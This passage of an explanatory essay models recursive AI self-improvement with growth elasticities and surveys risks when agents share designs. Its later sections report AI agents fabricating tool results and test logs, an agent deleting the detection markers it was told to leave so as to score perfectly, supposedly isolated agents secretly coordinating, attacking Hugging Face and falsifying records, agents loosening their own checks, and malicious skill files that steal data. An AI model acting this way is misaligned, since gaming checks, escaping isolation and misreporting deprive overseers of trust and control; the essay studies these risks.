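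*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI. Here, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train an equally capable AI model. Efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2.

Research puts ε well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below one, but they leave out any help AI gives researchers.

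### The loop through AI capability

More efficient algorithms let developers train a more capable model on the same computers, and that model can then help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. The loop adds to the direct effect of having more technology to build on.

Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that each 1% gain in capability raises yearly progress by 0.4%. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises yearly progress by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8%. The elasticities, 2 and 0.4, multiply because the second step acts on the capability gain from the first. If better models did not help with research, the loop would have no strength, however much efficiency raised capability.

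If the direct effect of existing technology has an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The two elasticities add because the same 1% improvement raises progress in both ways. So growth accelerates, although neither effect would be strong enough alone.

In this model, acceleration doesn't require AI to do all the research. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised an Anthropic risk report for leaving out the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. Full automation also doesn't guarantee acceleration, because returns can shrink too quickly, a possibility that Good's argument omits.

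### Two sectors that help each other

Progress in one field often speeds up research in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors. Each sector has its own technology and its own diminishing returns, but research and automation in one can make researchers in others more productive.

Take two sectors, software (S) and hardware (H). In each sector, yearly progress has an elasticity of 0.7 to the sector's own technology and 0.4 to the other's:

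Ṡ = S^0.7 × H^0.4

Ḣ = H^0.7 × S^0.4

Without the links, growth in both sectors would slow down. With links that have an elasticity of 0.4, a 1% improvement in both technologies raises progress in each by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1%, so growth accelerates. If it starts at 10% a year, it reaches 10.7% by the time both technologies have doubled. If the links have an elasticity of only 0.2, the total is 0.9%, and growth slows from 10% to 9.3% over the same doubling.

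The links can differ in strength. If their elasticities are a and b, the total is 0.7 + √(a × b), the dominant eigenvalue of the system.

| Help from hardware to software | Help from software to hardware | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.10 | Accelerates |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.10 | Accelerates |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.98 | Slows |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.70 | Slows |

In the last row, hardware progress speeds up software a lot, but software progress does nothing for hardware. Hardware slows down, and software eventually does too, because its gains never feed back to it through hardware. Each sector falls 0.3 short of one, so the links can make up the difference only if a × b is more than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

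### What sharing can change

Sharing designs reduces duplicated work. In these models, if agents stop repeating one another's tests and get twice as much useful research done, the growth rate doubles immediately, but afterwards it rises or falls just as it would have before. This happened to the ten machines in the opening example.

If better technology also increases the number of agents, sharing can change the elasticity. Suppose that 1% more technology lets the same computers run 0.5% more agents, and that the direct effect of technology is 0.7. With λ at 0.5, the extra agents add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.95. With λ at 0.7, they add 0.35, for a total of 1.05. Ord's range of λ for groups of agents runs from 0.5 to 0.7, so coordination might determine whether growth slows (a total below 1) or accelerates (a total above 1).

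Sharing can also strengthen the links between sectors. Chip designers who can use new AI tools as soon as they work will gain more from progress in software than designers who have to build their own. But a single transfer, such as one improved circuit, only moves hardware forward once. The elasticity rises only if hardware research keeps gaining more as software improves.

Shorter adoption delays don't change the total elasticity, but they make growth accelerate much faster. Suppose the two sectors with links of 0.4 can use each other's technology only after a delay. The growth rate still rises, but in the long run by only about a third during each delay. In a year, it would rise about 32-fold with a one-month delay, but only about 15% with a two-year delay. A delay also removes the singularity, because neither sector can use technology that the other hasn't yet delivered. Slow manufacturing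 could therefore restrain the growth of the whole network even if the links between its sectors were strong.

### Nine per cent against a threshold of fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether the loop through AI capability is already strong enough. They combine human researchers, AI agents and experimental computing into one quantity, research effort. Growth then accelerates if

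[λ / (1 − ε)] × r × c > 1,

where r is the elasticity of research effort to capability and c is the elasticity of capability to efficiency. This is the same condition as before. It just subtracts the direct effect, ε, from both sides and divides by what is left.

The return to research, λ / (1 − ε), is estimated from history. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have developers' staff and computing, which gives a ratio of 1. On these figures, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

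The research group Epoch AI measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Data on the training of past models implies that c is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Growth accelerates only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which requires each point to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

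Their estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, and the loop has 56% of the strength it needs.

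Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Research also needs experiments as well as labour, so engineers can become much faster without research speeding up as much. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Putting that range into the same calculation gives only 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate, covering every stage of training, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise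 the threshold.

So the calibration is a fair but not strong reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026. It also averages over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising because recent models help with research far more than early ones did. For example, Cunningham and colleagues say that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

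### A simulated singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When they assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

The two results are compatible, and the economist Basil Halperin worked on both papers. The main differences are in the assumptions:

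| | Cunningham and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the loop strong enough today? | What happens once AI does all software research? |
| Automation | The help that engineers report now | 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere |
| Progress outside AI software | Left out of the calibration | Speeds up research in other sectors |
| Money from economic growth | Left out of the calibration | Pays for more research |
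| Result | About 9% per point, with 15% needed | Singularity within six years |

Davidson and colleagues find that automation can offset diminishing returns in two ways. Better technology in one sector helps other sectors improve, as with software and hardware. Automation also raises output, some of which funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

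Cunningham and colleagues give a formula, not yet calibrated, for how extra economic output can make up for a weak research loop. Suppose the loop has 56% of the strength it needs, and the extra output pays only for computers to train larger models. By their formula, the economic effect could supply the other 44% if each ECI point raised output by about 7%.

The world economy is nowhere near growing by 7% per point, which would have nearly tripled it over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. A single AI company might manage such growth for a while, since leading developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. However, these developers pay for most of their computing with investors'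 money, and together they can't buy more chips than factories make.

The six-year figure therefore depends mainly on when AI can take over software research completely, which the simulation assumes. The result is alarming for anyone who expects that soon, but it doesn't help readers decide whether to expect it.

### Computing, data and people

A bottleneck can stop an acceleration that has already started. Amdahl's law applies here too. If training a model involves two processes that take equal time and AI can improve only one, AI can never make training more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI works through what it can improve, and then stalls.

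**Computing for experiments** is the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If agents propose a hundred experiments a day and the computers can run only ten, better agents help only by proposing better experiments. Economists have tried to measure how far extra labour can replace extra experiments in AI research, but their results are inconclusive.

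Larger training runs may also be necessary for better algorithms to pay off. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but 1.5-fold for small ones. As an extreme case, they consider the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability and T is training computation. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms, while doubling T as well raises capability to 400.

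But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more computers every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This makes the limit on training computation less rigid than the formula implies, though nobody knows by how much.

The supply of computers could well start to grow more slowly. It depends on electricity and capital, and on whether people will accept new data centres. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

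Spending more on running agents doesn't remove the problem either. In July 2026, METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up. The agents made early improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about where the limit lies, but it fits the pattern of agents picking the easy ideas and then struggling.

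**Data** may or may not limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Filtering poor text out of a training set seems to help only once. Practice tasks for later stages of training are more promising, because AI can help write them and a program can often check the answers. Other researchers have found that most algorithmic progress lets a model get more from the same data. If so, data shouldn't hold up the loop for long.

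People still do the parts of research that AI does badly. Naam discusses figures that OpenAI published on its internal research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. The July 2026 figure was similar to those for the previous months. Naam extrapolates from benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol should reach 80% on tasks of about four hours. The 16-fold gap suggests that real research is harder to automate than benchmark tasks, though it's only a rough comparison because the two kinds of task differ.

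AI's judgement about research may be improving faster. In a test by Anthropic, Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

None of these bottlenecks clearly rules out acceleration. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This makes sense because a task stops being a human bottleneck once AI can do it. But automating research doesn't immediately produce more chips, so computing seems the most likely of the three bottlenecks to make an acceleration short-lived.

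### Speed-ups inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their research, the simplest of which is the amount of code they ship. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in mid-2026 as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But agents make code easy to write, so the increase is weak evidence of how much faster the models improved.

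Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also measures what share of the company's AI research Claude does. AI "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. However, AI helped produce the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for such measurements.

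Staff surveys give the largest estimates of how much AI speeds up work, but they are the weakest evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and in a 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

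The best evidence so far comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published in November 2026. It used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall estimate is also about a doubling, but with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies only to abilities that are easy to measure.

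METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. New data, extra staff or a research breakthrough might have started it, but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check it.

For overall progress to double, research must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI helps with research work but doesn't directly supply more chips. Suppose, using figures from Cunningham and colleagues' paper, that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year and training computation growing 4.5-fold, with both contributing to capability in the same way. If computation kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have to become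 about 3.4 times as fast to double the total. The work behind that progress would have to speed up by even more, because of diminishing returns and limited computing for experiments.

The finding may have policy consequences. Anthropic has committed to stricter security and monitoring once AI has doubled the pace of progress. In November 2026, the company wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's report that the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

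### One doubling or many?

A growth rate that has doubled won't necessarily keep rising. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on whether the elasticities total more or less than one, and METR's doubling is consistent with either. Cotra calculates that if it does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

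Self-sustaining acceleration means that growth speeds up while outside inputs stay fixed, and Anthropic's inputs were not fixed. Its training computation kept growing, even if it didn't grow any faster than before. The company also started running agents in large numbers, with about 30,000 at work at any moment in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. Some of these increases in inputs give only a one-time boost. At OpenAI, for example, the share of research computing used for coding models can't grow another 100-fold if it has already passed 1%.

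METR's failure to find significant bottlenecks has the same limitation. It is good evidence that nothing was about to halt progress at Anthropic in October 2026. But the company was adding computers throughout, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

The case for compounding is that AI's contribution seems to be increasing with each model. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity really doubled between those two models, the gain would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points ahead. Such surveys are unreliable, so the true gain could easily be much smaller.

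In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median forecaster said 8%. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is now a doubling, with a tripling at the top of its range.

Scores from the next few models could help settle the question. If Anthropic's scores keep rising at the new rate, the company has probably had a large one-off gain from coding agents. If the scores rise faster with every model while spending on computing and agents grows no faster than before, that would be much stronger evidence that each improvement speeds up the next.

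## Risks: spreading faults and unequal access

AI systems that share designs copy the ones that score well, and a faulty design can score well because of its fault. The faster designs spread, the less time people have to notice a fault before other systems copy it. A developer that shares improvements only among its own systems may also pull ahead of other developers.

### A perfect score for hiding the problem

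When its working history grew long, DGM's base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes typed out a tool call and made up the result instead of running the tool. In one case, it wrote a log of six passing tests without running any of them. Sakana AI explains that such logs became part of the text the agent worked from, so it continued as if its code had passed the tests.

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 150 iterations to see whether it could stop agents from inventing tool calls. The scaffold recorded a special marker whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in text that the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three programming tasks, an agent earned one point for not inventing tool calls and, if it earned that point, a second for using real tools throughout.

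Agent 96 averaged 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage improved the logging of tool use and then tried ways of dealing with invented calls, such as deleting them from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the underlying problem remained.

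The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents, and they report that cheating was more common when the functions weren't hidden. But hiding them wasn't enough to prevent cheating, because the check relied on markers in code that the agents could edit.

Zhang and colleagues do not report that other agents inherited this change, but DGM's usual selection rule shows how they could. An agent that solves half its tasks honestly has a score factor of 0.50, while one that reaches 90% by cheating has a factor of 0.98. If neither has children yet, the cheat is almost twice as likely to become a parent, and its children start with the fault. (A perfect score would have taken it out of the draw, so a slightly less successful cheat is the greater danger.)

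### How fast a rewarded fault spreads

Take a large group of agents in which 1% have a change that raises their score without improving their work. In each round, every agent looks at one other agent at random and copies its design if it scored higher. An agent stays free of the fault only if it was free of it before and happened to look at another agent without it. After t rounds, the share without the fault is

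0.99^(2^t).

About 8% of the agents have the fault after three rounds, 47% after six and 92% after eight. A real improvement with the same advantage in score would spread at the same speed.

This also means that somebody has to correct the test before repairing the agents. An agent that removes the fault loses the points the fault earned, so under the old test it will copy the fault again from the next agent that has it. Once the test is corrected, designs without the fault score higher and can spread as fast as the fault did.

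### Checkers with the same blind spots

One precaution is to have other models check each change before anyone copies it. If two reviewers each miss one faulty change in ten and their mistakes are independent, one faulty change in a hundred gets past both. But if the second reviewer misses half of what the first one missed, one in twenty gets through.

Language models' mistakes are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

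This is a problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

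n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1 independent ones. The three models are worth 1.2, and adding any number of similar models would never bring the total above 1.3.

Choosing more varied models may help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If C(x) is the compressed size of one answer, C(y) that of another and C(xy) that of the two joined together, the distance between them is

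(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two answers that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately but 130 bytes together have a distance of 0.25, because they share many patterns. If they compress to 210 bytes together, the distance is 0.92. Tieman and Markou adjusted these distances for the mix of characters in each answer, then compared them with the mistakes the models shared on ten other benchmarks.

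The most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar ones (0.086 against 0.167), but still more than the zero expected by chance. The relationship between difference and correlated failure was fairly weak, though it pointed the same way on all ten benchmarks. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect on their own.

None of these studies tested models that review code by running it. Running a program can reveal errors that a reviewer would miss by only reading the code, so correlated errors probably matter most where the check is another model's opinion.

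### When a group overrides its members

Agents that influence one another can also reach outcomes that none of them would have chosen alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents drawn at random from a group each pick one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The rules don't require consensus, but groups nearly always reach one.

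Some groups amplified a slight preference their members already had. Others reliably settled on one word although their members started out neutral, and a few went against their members' initial preference. For example, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more converged on "gay", so testing one agent or a group of five would not have revealed the switch.

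The group size needed to make the outcome certain varied widely. For some combinations of model and words, two agents were enough, while for others chance still played a part in groups of about 10,000. The researchers simulated the large groups using response probabilities they had measured in the real models. Quadir, who summarised the work for City St George's, University of London, reports that the simulations went up to a million agents.

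*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence held steady or grew slightly as groups got larger, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less. Larger groups are therefore probably at least as easy to mislead.

Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on, which they distinguish from a conflict with human values. Their game has no right answer, because it rewards agreement itself. The result is therefore less worrying when agents choose designs by a sound test score than when they make decisions that no test settles, such as which reviewer to trust or when a piece of work is finished.

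### Malicious skill files

Some faults are deliberate. A skill file can do its advertised job well while also stealing the user's data, and tests that check only that job won't detect the theft.

Public collections of skill files have grown quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025, and by January 2026 two community registries offered 98,380 for download, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of seven registries that flagged 620 skills, and two reviewers confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. Of the malicious skills, 262 came from the three registries that claimed to run security checks.

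Most skills are harmless. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports on 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, 82 of which hid an attack inside something that looked legitimate. That is about one in 1,650, and the true number is probably higher because people reviewed only a sample of the skills that an automated scanner flagged. At the reported rate, an agent that copied 100 skills at random would have about a 6% chance of picking up at least one malicious skill. If the agent shared its whole library with other agents, they would get the malicious skill too.

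A malicious skill can keep spreading after it is removed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on one registry, ClawHub, and found that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors. A harmless-looking skill can also contain instructions to download a harmful one, so checking the first file may reveal nothing. In January 2026, no company that made agents had a registry covering all the skills in use, so nobody could recall every copy.

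### The exchange of July 2026

Information can also spread between agents that a developer is trying to keep apart. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

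By mistake, many of the agents had received impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to pass anyway. METR found that the group reached milestones the agents could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

The agents told one another what they had tried and what had happened, but that is no evidence that their designs improved or that any of them became a better agent. The incident is much better evidence of how quickly agents can organise once separation fails. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message.

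Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity. The overall account seems reliable, but the more detailed counts are estimates.

### Repairs spread too

Sharing can also help agents recover from faults. In the GEA experiment, broken agents repaired themselves much sooner when they had a working partner. A shared correction can reach as many agents as the fault did.

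*Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes ordinary work at Socket, a security company, where about 30 scheduled agents maintained a tool that patches software and coordinated only through the code-hosting site GitHub. In 15 days they fixed 450 reported problems, but at least 25 of the fixes were wrong. Within a day, 22 of the 25 had been reported, mostly by agents whose job was to look for bugs. The wait before the next release left time to correct 14 of them. Seven reached users uncorrected, although three of those had already been reported.

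That record is encouraging, but the 25 include only the faults that somebody found. The agents also wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the project's automated checks, and seven of those changes loosened the checks. People had to approve the work, but one reviewer approved 502 changes without asking for any revisions. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of deliberate gaming, but they did not test whether the agents' changes to the checks had let wrong fixes through.

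The delay before release helped a lot here. A group of agents could similarly have a few members try out a new design before the rest adopt it. In the example of the spreading fault, catching it after three rounds instead of six would leave 8% of the agents to repair instead of 47%. Waiting would also delay real improvements.

**Independent tests** help if the agents can neither edit them nor find out the answers. Jiang and Lysenko plan to compare such tests with Socket's ordinary checks. They need more than 800 fixes on each side to detect a halving of the error rate, which would take about three months. By then the agents may have a different base model and different instructions. Even a tamper-proof test covers only the faults its designers thought to look for.

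**Records of origin** let people trace a fault to its source and find every design that inherited it. Sakana AI credits DGM's record of code changes with exposing the missing markers. Records are less useful when agents copy an idea instead of a file. In GEA, an agent may rebuild another agent's tool in its own way, which leaves no matching code to search for. Records can also be false. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July incident, so records need the same protection from agents as tests do.

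**Rollback** restores an earlier design. It can't recover stolen data or undo an attack, and it may discard good changes made since the fault appeared. It also requires a clean version to return to. DGM's archive keeps many versions, but the social GPT-OSS populations in the skill-file experiment usually ended up with only descendants of a single early revision. If that revision had contained a fault, every surviving skill could have inherited it.

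Information is harder to roll back than code. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) warns that deleting a single message doesn't remove information that agents have already repeated to one another. If a developer then trains a model on those conversations, as MASS does with its agents' work, removing the information may require restoring older weights.

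### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Good designs may also spread too little. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks debating on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson's thought experiment about the UberTool company was part of the exchange. Both took seriously the idea that AI could make growth far faster, but they disagreed about how widely the gains would spread while that happened.

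Hanson used economic history to argue that the gains from AI would not stay with one small group. Farming and industry each raised growth enormously, and the gains spread because others copied, bought or traded for what worked. He thought an intelligent system needs a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge, and that no single team would discover most of them. He therefore expected systems that could exchange such pieces to do better than a system that had to produce everything itself.

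Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than a large stock of knowledge. Once a system could rewrite itself, it could use each improvement to find the next, without trading with anybody. He compared this to a nuclear reactor passing the point at which each fission sets off slightly more than one other. He expected such a system to improve too fast for rivals to copy, and pointed out that the AI programs of the time could hardly exchange what they had learned anyway. He therefore expected the system to gain a lead so large that nobody else could restrain it.

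### Can rivals use one another's improvements?

Language models have removed much of the obstacle that Yudkowsky described. Scaffold code, skill files and research papers are all text, so one company's model can use what another company's model wrote. DGM's scaffold improved models that were not used in the search. Gains also carried over to other programming languages, where an agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved only on Python tasks did about as well as one evolved on all the languages.

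Scaffolds don't transfer reliably, and some made agents worse on new tasks. A model's weights are much harder to share than its scaffold, because other developers can copy them only if the owner releases them or somebody steals them. Outsiders can train a student model on a released model's answers, but that takes time and computing power.

Kim and colleagues found that the best models' mistakes are the most alike, which is indirect evidence for Hanson. If one company had found a fundamentally different way to build a mind, its models would probably make different mistakes from everyone else's. The similarity could mean that developers learn from one another, or just that they train on much of the same text. It doesn't suggest that any of them has the kind of secret insight Yudkowsky had in mind.

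The improvements that AI systems have found so far also look more like Hanson's many small pieces. DGM's agents mostly built better editing tools, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But only a few companies can afford to train the strongest base models, and a rival that copies every published idea still needs the computers to train one.

### How far behind are open models?

The lag between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones is a rough measure of how fast abilities spread. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it used its capabilities index to estimate an average lag of about three months. The estimates used different methods, so the lag may not have shrunk by that much, and neither covers models released in 2026. Open models can also look better on benchmarks than they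 are in use if their developers train with those benchmarks in mind.

A lag of this size supports Hanson while growth is steady, but the same lag matters much more when growth is fast. If the leader's technology improves G-fold each year and followers have whatever the leader had L months ago, the leader is ahead by a factor of

G^(L/12).

| Leader's improvement in a year | Lead if followers are 3 months behind | Lead if followers are 12 months behind |
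|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 9-fold | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6 times | 1,000 times |

Algorithmic efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year. At that rate, being three months behind is a minor disadvantage. In the model of mutual improvement, growth keeps accelerating if the elasticities total more than one, and a three-month delay could then become a serious disadvantage.

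The lag might also change. Followers who could use the leader's AI for their own research might catch up faster as that AI improved, while those without access would not have this help.

The years since 2008 have fitted Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Several companies have built strong models, and none has gained a permanent lead over all the others. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after a system can greatly improve itself. If no system has yet reached that point, the competition so far is only weak evidence against him.

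### What companies keep to themselves

The lag is measured between released models, but companies use better ones internally. The main model behind the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release. Anthropic's staff rated their best internal model well above Claude Mythos 5. If a company's internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, an open model that trails the public one by three months is nine months behind the internal one.

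Private use strengthens Yudkowsky's case because it blocks some of the ways improvements normally spread. Outsiders can't train a student model on the answers of a model they can't query, or inspect a scaffold that a company keeps to itself. The company can still share every improvement among thousands of its own agents.

However, a company whose internal models are ahead of what the public can use isn't necessarily ahead of other companies, which have internal models of their own. Staff change jobs and take ideas with them, and rivals can learn from a released product what is possible, even if they can't learn how it was done. A decisive lead would depend on the gap between the companies' best internal systems, which nobody outside these companies can measure.

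Secrecy also makes faults harder to catch. METR could examine the July incident because OpenAI invited its investigators in, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. But if a fault spreads among agents that only one company uses, outsiders may not learn of it unless the company notices and discloses it.
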